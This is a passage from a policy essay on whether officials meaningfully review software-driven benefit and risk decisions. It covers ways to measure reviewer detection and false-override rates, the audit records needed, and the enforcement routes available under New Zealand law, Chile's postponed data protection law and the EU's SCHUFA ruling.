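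Advisers had the authority to change a profile, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An override rate from one of those offices would mostly measure what the manager allowed. A government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

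Advisers who disagreed with a profile might also have changed an answer instead of recording an override. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, which left some room for interpretation.

### Signs that an official looked

A short review time can show that no review happened. If reading Ruth's payslips takes at least a minute and Daniel accepts the recommendation to decline her claim after four seconds, he hasn't read them. A long review time proves much less, because he may have left her claim open while he was at lunch.

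Averages can conceal the problem. If Daniel spends ten minutes on each of ten claims and ten seconds on each of the other eighty, his average is about 75 seconds, which may look acceptable, but his median is ten seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median with the time available and monitoring the length of the queue. The right amount of time still depends on the task. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

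Counting completed cases without measuring their quality is worse. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. The EDPS cites investigations that found many employees processed notices without a proper review. A manager looking only at output would have thought these employees were doing well.

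A log of opened files comes closer to showing what Daniel examined. If he never opened the payslips, he couldn't have found the back pay in them. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between having the right information and being able to detect the relevant cues in it, and the log shows only whether he had the information. Also, if managers start counting clicks, officials will learn to open every payslip and close it without reading it.

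The agency could make better use of the log by checking claims where it later found the software was wrong. If officials who had opened the payslips overrode the software on those claims no more often than officials who hadn't, the agency probably needs to teach officials about back pay rather than require them to open more documents. The comparison isn't perfect, because officials may open payslips mainly when a claim already looks odd.

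Written reasons can show whether a reviewer made a correct override for a good reason. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" when an overseer rejects a wrong recommendation and names the criterion it violated. If Daniel overrides "decline" and writes that the $2,400 was wages owed from the previous year, he has found the error, whereas if he writes only that Ruth "seems honest", he has corrected the result by luck.

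The reasons officials give for mistaken overrides are also useful. *Beyond Accuracy* sorts 934 reasons that AI overseers gave for rejecting correct recommendations. Some overseers cited real contrary evidence, while others rejected a recommendation only because nothing confirmed that a criterion was met, or because they couldn't tell which option a piece of text described. An agency that sorted its officials' reasons this way would learn whether to improve their training or the screen they use.

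*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) treats repeated approvals without comment as evidence of hurried review. That is a reasonable warning sign, but requiring comments would probably fill the files with stock phrases. Software can also draft a plausible reason for either decision, so a well-written explanation is no longer good evidence that an official considered the case.

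### Finding out whether the decision was right

To calculate d and f, somebody has to establish which outputs were wrong. One way is a blind second decision. The agency removes the score, the recommendation and the first official's decision from a file, and a second official decides the case from everything else. The second official needs the full facts, because someone who saw only what was on Daniel's screen would repeat his mistake.

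The choice of sample matters. Reviewer A accepted 952 outputs and overrode 48, so a random tenth of the cases would contain only about five overrides. The agency would do better to recheck all 48 overrides and a random 200 of the acceptances. Suppose the second official agrees with 30 of the overrides and finds 15 errors among the 200 acceptances. Scaling up 15 in 200 to all 952 acceptances gives about 71 missed errors, so

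d ≈ 30 / (30 + 71) ≈ 30%

The other 18 overrides changed right outputs, and about 881 of the acceptances were of right outputs, so f is about 2%. Because 200 is a fairly small sample, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 21% to 41%. That is precise enough to distinguish A from B but not to rank two similar reviewers.

This calculation assumes that the second official is always right. If she makes random mistakes in 5% of cases, she will wrongly find fault with many good acceptances, and A's d will appear to be about 21% instead of 30%. The agency can reduce this problem by having a third person settle disagreements. A shared misunderstanding is harder to detect. If nobody in the office knows that the law lets them disregard back pay, both officials will refuse Ruth and the audit will count the refusal as correct. Someone from outside the office should therefore recheck part of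 the sample.

Some decisions also leave room for reasonable disagreement. The agency can have two officials decide the same cases without seeing the software's output, to find out how often they disagree. Disagreement over a discretionary payment isn't necessarily an error, and counting it as one would make the software and its reviewers look worse than they are.

The sample must include cases that no reviewer saw. Suppose the software sends only 40 of its 100 wrong outputs to an official, who corrects 30 of them. The official's d is 75%, but the system as a whole corrects only 30% of its errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services and not the similarly titled work on AI overseers, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The calculation above doesn't depend on that study's experiment, which covered one task and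 one model and did not observe reviewers' decisions.

With planted test cases, the agency doesn't have to work out the right answer afterwards. It adds invented or old claims to Daniel's queue with outputs it knows to be right or wrong, such as a refusal caused by back pay. The agency uses the wrong outputs to measure d and the right ones to measure f. Some of the right outputs should look suspicious, because a nervous official is likely to reject them.

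Tests are easier to make realistic when they use old cases. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, with help from a machine learning version of RisCanvi. Prisons could build tests for their own staff in the same way. But a sensible prediction can turn out wrong by chance, so a test needs many cases to measure anyone's skill reliably.

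Small samples are a problem for benefit cases as well. If Daniel catches six of 20 planted errors, his d is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The agency should pool the results for an office before drawing conclusions about individuals. It must also stop the invented claims from triggering payments or letters, and allow for the time they take from real claimants.

Planted errors can easily be too obvious. An office that tests its staff with missing decimal points will get a high d but won't learn whether they catch errors in back pay. Staff may also behave differently if they can recognise a test, so the agency should tell them that tests happen without saying which claims are tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly because they keep reviewers in practice. That is a good reason to use them, but if an office later stops testing, its earlier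 results may overstate how well its staff catch errors.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare tests like these with simple checklists. A checklist might ask whether the reviewer has been trained and can stop the system. It needs few resources, but Reviewer B could pass it. Tests of whether people catch errors need expert staff, and the agency may have to repeat them when the software or the reviewers change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing where the results are unclear. For systems that refuse people income, it seems safer to test a small sample even when the checklist result is clear, because that result can still be wrong.

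Appeal outcomes take less work to collect because an agency already has them, but they cover only people who know about a decision and can challenge it. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that unemployed people in Poland and Austria had no right to question or appeal their profile, so a lack of successful appeals there would not show whether review was substantive. In Spain, only 35% of the women in the Eticas audit knew their VioGén score. According to AlgorithmWatch, Catalan prisoners would find it very difficult to appeal against a RisCanvi result because judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker.

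Appeals also miss mistakes in the claimant's favour and can be decided on new documents, so the share that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate. They are better for discovering new kinds of error. If three people win appeals because of back pay, the agency should search its other refusals for large one-off payments and plant a similar case in its next test.

### The minimum record

An outsider can calculate d and f from four counts: wrong outputs that officials overrode, wrong outputs they accepted, right outputs they overrode and right outputs they accepted.

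d = wrong outputs overridden / all wrong outputs

f = right outputs overridden / all right outputs

When the agency has rechecked only a sample, each case must count for as many cases as it represents. In the example, each of the 200 rechecked acceptances stands for 952/200, or 4.76, cases, while each override stands for itself. The agency would need to keep at least the following:

| Record | For which cases | Purpose |
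|---|---|---|
| A case number without a name | All, including those no official saw | Link the other entries and count the total |
| The software's version and first output | All | Establish what there was to override |
| The official's decision, or a note that no official took part | All | Count overrides and acceptances |
| Any change to the facts after the output appeared | All | Find overrides that officials made by editing the facts |
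| The correct answer, and who determined it | Rechecked and planted cases | Separate wrong outputs from right ones |
| The chance of selection for rechecking | Rechecked cases | Scale the sample up to the whole |

The first output is easy to lose. Suppose Daniel notices the back pay and deletes it from Ruth's income. The software recalculates her average and changes its recommendation to "grant", which he accepts. If the system keeps only the latest output, the record will show that he agreed with the software, even though his correction changed its recommendation.

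Predictions take longer to check. Dribia Data Research had to work out from prison incident records whether some of the predicted behaviour had occurred, and recommended that Catalonia collect outcome data systematically. An agency that uses a risk score should decide in advance which outcome counts and how long to wait for it. Otherwise, it can later choose the definition that makes its reviewers look best.

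The outsider also needs to draw the sample and read some of the complete files. Otherwise the agency decides both which cases to recheck and what the right answers were. If a private company runs the software, the contract should secure this access from the start. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), a guide for the Inter-American Development Bank, recommends clauses that permit unlimited audits by the agency or a third party and require access to the source code and technical documents.

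Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to complete files but a weak one for withholding the counts. Martínez Garay praises Catalonia for publishing anonymised prison data in spreadsheets that any researcher can analyse. A benefit agency could publish a similar spreadsheet with one row per claim, showing the software's first output, the official's decision and, for rechecked claims, the correct answer.

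## Whether the rules can be enforced in New Zealand and Chile

Ruth has only her own refusal letter, not a spreadsheet of the agency's decisions. She suspects that Daniel approved a score without looking at her payslips, and she wants to find out, prove it and get the decision changed. In New Zealand she would have good rights to an explanation, but it would be harder to prove that nobody had reviewed her claim. Chile has passed a law that would give her a right to human intervention, but a second law has postponed it until October 2027.

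### Asking for the rules and the reasons in New Zealand

Section 22 of the Official Information Act lets people obtain the internal rules that an agency uses to make decisions about them, whether those rules are in a manual, a circular, a desk file or a computer system. If Ruth's agency were in New Zealand, she could ask for the averaging rule, the staff instructions on one-off payments, and any guidance on when to depart from the software's recommendation. If the guidance required staff to accept "decline" unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, she would learn that Daniel was not meant to overrule a "decline" on his own.

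Section 23 covers the reasons for her own refusal. If an agency's decision or recommendation about a particular person directly affects that person's rights or interests, and the person asks within a reasonable time, the agency must write a statement of its findings on the important facts, the information behind them and its actual reasons.

*The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026) discusses how these rights apply to software. It is a February 2026 letter to a member of the public from the Office of the Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public agencies. The letter, signed by an adviser, Gareth Derby, gives a general view and is not a ruling on a specific case. Derby writes that when a person makes a decision with AI's help, the agency will probably have to mention the AI, describe what it does and the parameters it works within, and explain its part in the decision.

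If Daniel just clicked to accept the software's recommendation to decline the claim, an honest statement would say so, which could be awkward for Ruth's agency. A paragraph on why the back pay should count would look much better, but it would be false if he never thought about the back pay. In Derby's words, section 23 isn't a chance "to re-write history with the benefit of hindsight".

Daniel decides ninety claims a day and probably won't remember Ruth's. Somebody will have to reconstruct his reasons from the file, perhaps in good faith, and the result may read exactly like the reasons of an official who had studied the payslips. Derby therefore tells agencies to record the real reasoning at the time of the decision. An agency that has only the score and the click can't comply properly with section 23, even if it wants to.

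Section 22 also works better for some software than others. The averaging rule is plainly a rule, and Ruth could check it with a calculator. The risk score comes from weights that a computer estimated from past claims. If the model were a logistic regression, she could at least see which facts had raised her score, but she would learn nothing from a neural network's tens of thousands of numbers. The instructions to Daniel may be more useful to her than the model, since they would show what he was supposed to do with a score of 82.

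Neither section would show her the pattern across the office. To see that, she could make an ordinary request under the same Act for the number of claims each official decides in a day and how often officials override the software. If Daniel decides ninety claims in seven and a half hours, he averages five minutes on each. That would be good evidence that the office is rushed, but it wouldn't prove that he skipped Ruth's payslips. An ordinary request also covers only information the agency holds, so there may be no override figures to release.

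### What the Ombudsman can add

Ruth can complain to the Ombudsman, who can also investigate without a complaint. The Ombudsman can compel anyone to hand over relevant documents, even if they are under a duty of secrecy, so an investigator could get Daniel's activity log and compare it with the reasons the agency gave Ruth.

If Ruth complained, the Office of the Ombudsman would put the onus on the agency to show that its decision was reasonable, adequately documented and justified on the facts. She wouldn't need to show that Daniel had clicked without reading. If the records are incomplete, the Ombudsman may not accept that the decision was sound. This helps someone in Ruth's position considerably, because the agency has all the evidence about how it treated her claim.

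Derby lists several things that an agency using AI might have to show, two of which fit her case well. One is that officials exercised any discretion without an input that "effectively fettered", or restricted, it. A screen with no button for changing the result would fail that test. A red score and a demanding daily target are harder to classify, because Daniel could still have departed from the recommendation. The word "effectively" suggests that an investigator would look at what officials can do in practice, but the letter gives no threshold for how much pressure is too much.

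The other concerns fairness to Ruth. An agency may need to give someone an adequate chance to comment on damaging information that it relies on and that the person didn't know about. Ruth knew her own income, but not that the software had compared her with past claimants and rated her a high risk for overpayment. If the score influenced Daniel, she could argue that he should have told her about it before refusing her claim. An agency that took this seriously might find it simpler to hide the score from officials who decide claims, which would also remove one source of automation bias.

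The Public Records Act 2005 supports the investigation. It requires agencies to keep full and accurate records, including of work they contract out, and forbids them to destroy public records without the Chief Archivist's authority. An agency would struggle to justify a system that overwrites the software's first recommendation whenever an official edits the facts. But "full and accurate" is a general phrase, and an agency might sincerely believe that recording the final decision and its date is enough for a small benefit claim.

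The main weakness is that an Ombudsman can't cancel a refusal. The Ombudsman can find that the decision was unreasonable, unlawful or wrong, and can recommend that the agency reconsider it. Agencies have good reasons to comply, since a public finding against them is embarrassing and they will have to deal with the Ombudsman again. But an agency with a large backlog might accept the finding about Ruth and still leave Daniel's target unchanged.

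### Courts, appeals and privacy complaints

The High Court can set a decision aside through judicial review if it was unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have decided differently. Ruth could argue that the law gave Daniel discretion to leave out the back pay and that he never exercised it. She could also argue that he let the software decide when Parliament had given the decision to an official.

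The first argument is probably easier to prove. The payslips were in the file, and a statement of reasons that doesn't mention the $2,400 would suggest that he overlooked it. The agency might reply that the law allows an official to leave out a one-off payment but doesn't oblige anyone to consider doing so. Ruth would answer that an official who doesn't know about a discretion, or treats the computer's answer as final, hasn't decided against using that discretion.

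The second argument requires evidence of what Daniel did, and he could give a sworn statement that he had looked at everything. Without a log, the court would have little basis for disbelieving him. Even if Ruth won, the judge would usually send the claim back for a fresh decision, which could be another refusal with better reasons. Few people would pay a lawyer for that chance at a weekly rent supplement. An advocacy group might, because a judgment on one claim could affect how the agency handles thousands of others.

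Parliament can also remove the second argument. The 2026 social security amendment does this by letting approved software make certain benefit decisions, and the Customs and Excise Act 2018 contains a similar power for customs decisions. Where such a power applies, a decision isn't unlawful merely because no official considered the case. A claimant could still argue that the agency applied the law wrongly or ignored the conditions for using the system. But an agency that keeps a careless official may be easier to challenge in court than one that has switched to approved software, which gives agencies an odd incentive to replace officials.

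An ordinary benefit appeal is quicker and much cheaper than judicial review. If the person hearing it notices the back pay, Ruth will get her supplement. Courts generally expect people to appeal first, so most cases will end at the appeal. But the appeal decides whether Ruth qualifies, and she may win without anyone asking whether Daniel looked at her payslips or learning how the office makes its decisions.

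Ruth could also use the Privacy Act 2020. It lets her ask for the information the agency holds about her, which should include the score, and request corrections, though it gives her no general right to a human decision. An agency must also take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate and not misleading before using it. Ruth's average of $980 is calculated correctly but is misleading about what she lives on. She could complain to the Privacy Commissioner, and the Human Rights Review Tribunal can award damages if a breach harmed her. Her claim would be about bad information, so its outcome would not settle whether Daniel had reviewed her case.

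| Route | What Ruth could get from it | Does it test whether Daniel looked? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22 request | Internal rules and staff instructions | No |
| Section 23 request | A statement of the actual reasons | Only if someone can check the statement |
| Ombudsman complaint | An investigation and a recommendation | Yes, if the records exist |
| Benefit appeal | The supplement | Not usually |
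| Privacy complaint | Her information, a correction or damages | Not directly |
| Judicial review | A fresh decision | Yes, but she has to make the case |

Her best course is probably to request the rules and reasons at once, appeal within the month, and complain to the Ombudsman if the reasons look invented. That is a lot to ask of someone who is short of rent money. This course also depends on her suspecting that software was involved, which her letter doesn't mention.

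### The Algorithm Charter after its first year

The voluntary Algorithm Charter could have made this easier by having agencies publish what their software does and what officials do with it. Taylor Fry's consultants found almost universal support for the charter in the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (data.govt.nz, 2021). They also found that the 27 agencies that had signed by then had made reasonable progress, particularly in listing their algorithms and sorting them by risk, but that most were still far from complying fully.

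Taylor Fry interviewed 25 agencies and experts, sent questionnaires to others and read documents. This was a sensible way to learn what agencies found difficult, but interviews with the people who run a system can't show whether officials review its outputs. The consultants also reviewed only how agencies implemented the Charter, because the terms of reference excluded its wording, its voluntary nature and its outcomes.

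Some changes since 2020 were at least partly due to the Charter. Agencies had set up ethics committees, hired staff and published information about their algorithms. Some had begun asking suppliers harder questions about whether anyone could interpret their models. But several other frameworks for using data existed at the same time, so Taylor Fry couldn't always tell which changes would have happened without the Charter.

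The review made 24 suggestions. Several concern enforcement in a broad sense:

- Agencies and experts said there was no clear body to go to for advice or oversight, and Taylor Fry suggested that the government consider creating one.
- Public information was fragmented, so it suggested a register of algorithms that someone would update every year.
- It thought the Charter's "light regulatory nature" limited how much it could reassure the public. Some experts proposed non-binding audits, modelled on the five-yearly audits of how agencies keep public records.

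An annual register would help Ruth most at the beginning, because she could look up her agency's score. An audit would help more with proof if the auditors looked at decision logs. If they only checked that the agency had named a contact person and published an explanation, Daniel's office would pass. data.govt.nz also reports that not all agencies had expertise in "ensuring appropriate human oversight", but the two suggestions on that theme are mostly about measuring bias.

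Some of this has happened. Stats NZ's later impact assessment guide replaced the simple risk rating, which agencies had found too limited. The government now surveys agencies about their uses of AI, but Ruth can't learn from a survey total which system scored her. The central hub for AI registries was still a plan in 2026. More than four years after the review, the Law Commission found that overarching standards were still missing.

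### Asking in Chile

Suppose Ruth lives in Santiago instead and asks about the software. Chile's Transparency Council has tested how public bodies respond to such requests. In September 2025 its staff posed as ordinary members of the public and sent requests to 18 central government bodies, so the answers are a fair guide to what a citizen would get. The Council published the results in a May 2026 report.

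The Consejo para la Transparencia chose these bodies because documents suggested they were using software to help deliver benefits or services. It relied mainly on replies to an earlier letter to 1,254 public bodies, in which 20 central administration bodies said they used automated or semi-automated decision systems. It also searched official websites and a university's register of public algorithms.

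Ten of the 18 reported 14 systems in total, one of which was no longer in use. Of the other eight, four said they had no such system, even though the requests had named particular tools. The housing department, for instance, said it had none when asked about automatic applications for a middle-class housing subsidy. Two hospitals said that their tools, a waiting-list manager and a model that predicts risk, did not count as decision systems. A regional health service had stopped using its tool. The agricultural development institute was still working out whether its systems were automated.

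Some of these answers may be correct, since the Council was working from documents that could have been out of date. But the Council's definition includes any technology that assists an official's decision, and a model that predicts a patient's risk might well do that. As with "substantial" involvement in New Zealand, the agency is the first to decide whether the rules apply to it, and a citizen who is told "we have no such system" has little reason to keep asking.

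The systems that agencies did report were poorly documented:

| What the Council asked for | Systems for which agencies supplied it | Systems for which they said it did not exist | Systems for which they refused or did not supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manual or the criteria for decisions | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Result, progress or audit reports | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Five bodies said they had no result, progress or audit reports for at least one system. The education department had a reasonable explanation for its school admissions algorithm. The project was still under way, and the department had only just contracted the University of Chile to evaluate and adapt the algorithm. The only report that the Council specifically describes as an audit covered the household registry behind a socioeconomic rating that the government uses in 21 programmes and procedures, including school meals and several scholarships.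 That audit dated from 2018, seven years earlier, and the system may have changed since.

Six bodies broke the rules on access to information, five by giving incomplete answers and one by answering late. The pension institute said it had no manual for its three systems, but the Council found that it did have criteria for assigning benefits and hadn't supplied them. The science department had no documents about its open data robot, because the ministerial team that developed it had left office in March 2022. Two health departments forwarded requests to each other, and one never answered the part it received. These are ordinary administrative failures, but an official who can't find the system's documentation won't be able to explain a decision to Ruth either.

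She might find more on an agency's website. Ten bodies had a page for algorithmic transparency, as the Council's Resolution 372 recommends, but only three published details of any system there. The other seven said they had nothing to report. Six other bodies had told the Council about a working system but had no such page. The three that published details did so fairly well, explaining what their systems were for, how the agency used the results in its decisions, and where to send questions or complaints, although two gave only a general contact address.

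The Council tested disclosure, not the quality of human review. It asked for manuals, contracts, reports and data protection rules. It did not ask how long officials spend on a case, how often they depart from the software, or whether anyone had checked if those departures were right. An agency could have answered every question promptly and published an exemplary web page while its staff accepted every score, and some of the agencies with missing manuals may have had careful officials. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can't easily find out how well officials review cases, which is the first obstacle to enforcing a rule on human review.

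If an agency withholds a document, Ruth can complain to the Council, which can order the agency to release it. Fonasa and SUSESO withheld technical material on the grounds that releasing it would hinder their supervisory work. That argument makes some sense for rules that detect fraud, since people could learn to avoid them, but it is much less convincing for an audit of errors or a count of overrides.

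Agencies could act before any dispute arises, when they write their purchasing documents. Chile's 2022 standard tender terms for data science and AI projects let the buyer ask for an independent audit of an algorithm that might disadvantage a protected group, and use the contract to make the supplier explain how the system reaches its results. Both are optional, so whether Ruth's lawyer ever sees such an audit may depend on what a purchasing officer wrote several years earlier.

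### Challenging the decision in Chile

Ruth can challenge the refusal without proving anything about software. Chile's administrative procedure law, Law 19.880, requires decisions that affect people's rights to state their factual and legal grounds. She could ask the agency to reconsider and, in many cases, ask a more senior official to review the decision. She could go to a court of appeals if she believed the refusal violated a constitutional right covered by Chile's protection procedure. The Comptroller General, who checks whether public bodies act lawfully, could also examine a complaint.

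A court may well find it easier to rule that reasons were inadequate than that no official reviewed the case. If the only reason in Ruth's refusal letter is that her average income was over the limit, a judge can see that it doesn't mention the back pay. But the judge would need to know what happened on Daniel's screen to find that he never considered her case. Ruth might win because the agency explained its decision poorly, and the agency might respond by giving Daniel a better template. Software could fill in that template, and the next judge would see a well-reasoned letter that no official had thought about.

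### A right to human intervention, postponed

Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, would address automated decisions directly. The official gazette, Diario Oficial (2024), published it on 13 December 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. But in late November, the gazette published another law that postponed it to 15 October 2027, according to Diario Financiero's *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso*.

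The most relevant provision, article 8 bis, gives people the right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions "based on" automated processing of their personal data when those decisions have legal effects or significantly affect them. Creating a profile of someone counts as automated processing, so Ruth's risk score should too.

#### Whether it would cover Daniel

The article doesn't contain the words "based solely on", which could matter a great deal because a law limited to solely automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add an official who clicks "accept". On a broad reading of the Chilean text, Ruth's refusal was based on automated processing whether or not Daniel clicked "accept", and she wouldn't have to prove that his review was only formal.

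A decent argument supports a narrower reading. The article also gives people a right to human intervention, which would be strange to offer someone whose case a human had already decided. That suggests the drafters were mainly thinking of decisions made without a person. A broad reading could also cover almost everything a modern agency does, since few officials decide anything without some calculation by a computer. Asking how much the score contributed to the result would be a middle position. That seems the most sensible approach to me, but it would bring back the problem of proving what Daniel did.

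The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has given express consent in advance, or when a law provides for the decision and requires safeguards. The last exception matters most for public bodies, because they usually act under a statute. A future Chilean benefit law could authorise automated refusals, much as New Zealand's has done.

Even then, the agency would have to protect the person's rights to get information and an explanation, obtain human intervention, express a point of view and ask for a review of the decision. This list is better than anything in New Zealand's Privacy Act. However, the article doesn't define human intervention or specify when it has to happen, so Ruth's agency could offer it only to people who object and assign the job to an official with no more time than Daniel has.

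#### How she would use it

Ruth would first write to the agency, which would have 30 days to answer and could extend that once by 30 more. If it refused, it would have to give reasons and tell her that she had 30 working days to complain to the new Personal Data Protection Agency. If it didn't reply in time, she could complain immediately. She might wait two months before the regulator saw her case. By then, her month for an ordinary appeal would be over, so she would need to pursue the appeal as well as the complaint.

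While the agency considers an objection, Ruth could also ask it to temporarily stop processing her data, and it would have to respond within two working days. This helps someone who wants to stop an unwelcome use of a score, but it could backfire for Ruth because the agency can't pay her without using her data.

Detection would improve the most. Under article 14 ter, organisations must publish that they make automated decisions, with meaningful information about the logic and expected consequences. This would turn part of what Resolution 372 recommends into a legal duty. The law also puts the burden on organisations to prove that they process data lawfully, although an agency might do so without showing that anyone reviewed a particular claim. El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), an opinion column, adds that some automated decisions will require an impact assessment, and argues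 that organisations should start on one without waiting for the regulator.

#### Why nobody can enforce it yet

The regulator has no governing council. Marusic (2026), in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, reported in August that it should have been operating by 1 June and that associations of large companies wanted a delay. They argued that without a regulator they couldn't be sure what the law required.

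President José Antonio Kast proposed three council members in March but withdrew the list after criticism. A second list did not get enough votes in the Senate in May. In September, his government sent Congress a bill to postpone the law and change the council. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) explains that the final version also provides for appointing the council early. The government expects the council to set out how the law applies before it takes effect.

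The council will now have five members instead of three. Kast nominated five people nine days after the postponement appeared in the gazette, in his third attempt to fill the council. Two thirds of the senators in office must approve the list as a whole, so an objection to one nominee can hold up the other four. If the senators reject the list, Kast has 15 days to propose another, according to Diario Financiero. The high threshold should encourage nominees whom both sides can accept, which is valuable for a body that will have to investigate the government, but so far it has kept the council from being formed.

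Legal 500's *Comisión de Constitución aprueba en general la postergación* (2026) describes a less drastic proposal that former senator Felipe Harboe made to Congress. He suggested letting the rights take effect on 1 December 2026 and delaying only the regulator's powers to inspect and punish. The government preferred to postpone everything while letting the regulator start work on guidance, to give businesses, especially smaller ones, time to adapt.

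I think Harboe's version is better for people in Ruth's position. She couldn't have had her agency fined, but the law would have required it to publish its use of automated decisions and answer her objection. The government's concern about small firms is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for giving another ten and a half months to ministries, which have lawyers and technical staff and have known about the law since 2024.

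Public bodies need time to prepare, and Senado de Chile's account of the bill, *Protección de datos personales* (2026), gives this as one reason for the delay, along with companies' need for time. An official guide, Wikiguías' *guia practica implementacion nueva ley datos personales*, already explained how to apply the law before the original date. According to Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *La "hoja de ruta" de la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), a ministerial advisory commission had also recommended a data protection officer in every public service, as well as internal committees, staff training and procedures for people to exercise their rights. A data protection officer could help Ruth by asking, from inside the agency, to see Daniel's log. But the officer would need a clear instruction to look at how people review automated results, because security breaches and consent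 forms could easily take up the whole job.

Until October 2027, the 1999 law still applies. It allows public bodies to process personal data without consent for matters within their legal authority, provided they follow its other rules. Ruth's agency could probably rely on that to calculate her score.

#### The AI bill

A separate bill on artificial intelligence was before the Senate in March 2026. *La Agencia de Datos que Chile espera hace dos décadas* (Matus, 2026) reports that it would give the same regulator powers to supervise AI and penalise breaches. Matus, a privacy lawyer, argued that this made the council members' technical experience even more important.

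Giving one regulator both jobs helps in cases like Ruth's, which involve personal data and a predictive model. She wouldn't have to work out which regulator to approach, and the same investigators could obtain the score, the instructions to staff and the activity log. But the regulator will also have to deal with banks, shops, hospitals and data breaches across the country. Reading logs to find out whether benefit officials open payslips is slow, and a new agency with a long queue of complaints may not get to it for years.

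## How courts and regulators elsewhere test human involvement

Even a regulator with plenty of time to read Daniel's activity log would need a legal test for deciding what it proves. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't provide that test by itself, and an agency can get around the ban by having an official approve every result the software produces, then saying that a person made each decision. European courts have tried to close this loophole by looking at how far a score determined the result. Under British law, human involvement now counts only if it is meaningful. Canada's federal rules apply whether software helps an official or replaces one.

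### Europe's ban and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

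The word "solely" creates the loophole, which the Court of Justice of the European Union greatly narrowed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). People usually call the case SCHUFA, after a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay loans. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

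The Court considered the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score by profiling OQ. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score affected people significantly. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

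Otherwise, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have said it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, says this settles a long dispute among lawyers. The rule would matter to Ruth, who can't object to software she doesn't know about. Chile's postponed data protection law also contains a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the country's regulator could interpret it the same way.

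### Ruth's score under SCHUFA

If Ruth's agency were in Germany, she would have a good argument. The software produced the 82 and the word "decline" before Daniel opened her claim, and losing a rent supplement affects her significantly. If Daniel's office refuses nearly everyone with a red score, the score may count as the decision. The agency would then need a law authorising decisions made this way, and a general power to process claimants' data probably wouldn't be enough. According to the Court, such a law must oblige the agency to minimise errors and must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result.

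The ruling doesn't fit Ruth's case perfectly, though, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court's concern about explanations depended partly on that. Ruth's agency both calculates the score and refuses the claim, so it can't say that somebody else has the explanation. A judge might therefore see less need to treat the score as a separate decision.

It's also unclear how much influence is enough. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's factual finding about how banks used the scores. The ruling gives no threshold for cases where a score influences officials less than it influenced the banks.

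Comparing claims on either side of the score where the recommendation changes is a better test than a high rate of agreement alone. Suppose the software recommends "decline" for scores of 80 or more. Claims scoring 79 and 80 should be much alike, so officials who weigh each case should refuse about the same share of both. If Daniel's office refuses 12% of claims scoring 79 and 88% of those scoring 80, the recommendation probably explains most of the difference. The agency would need enough claims near that score to rule out chance. It would also have to check that nothing else changes there, such as which documents officials receive.

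The agency might reply that Ruth's average income, not her risk score, led to the refusal. This is only a partial defence, because software also calculated the average and Article 22 covers more than risk scores. But officials have used computers to apply income limits for decades, and a court may be reluctant to call every calculation a decision.

With child-risk scores, the doubt is whether the effect on the person is serious enough. Chile's ranked list led to an offer of voluntary support. A court might not consider being left off the list, or receiving an unwanted visit, as serious as being refused a loan.

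### Austria's employment algorithm

Austrian courts have applied SCHUFA to a public agency's own score. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court, describes a system belonging to the public employment service, AMS. The system used facts such as age, sex, education, health and work history to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period, then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final decision. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still get 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialist training.

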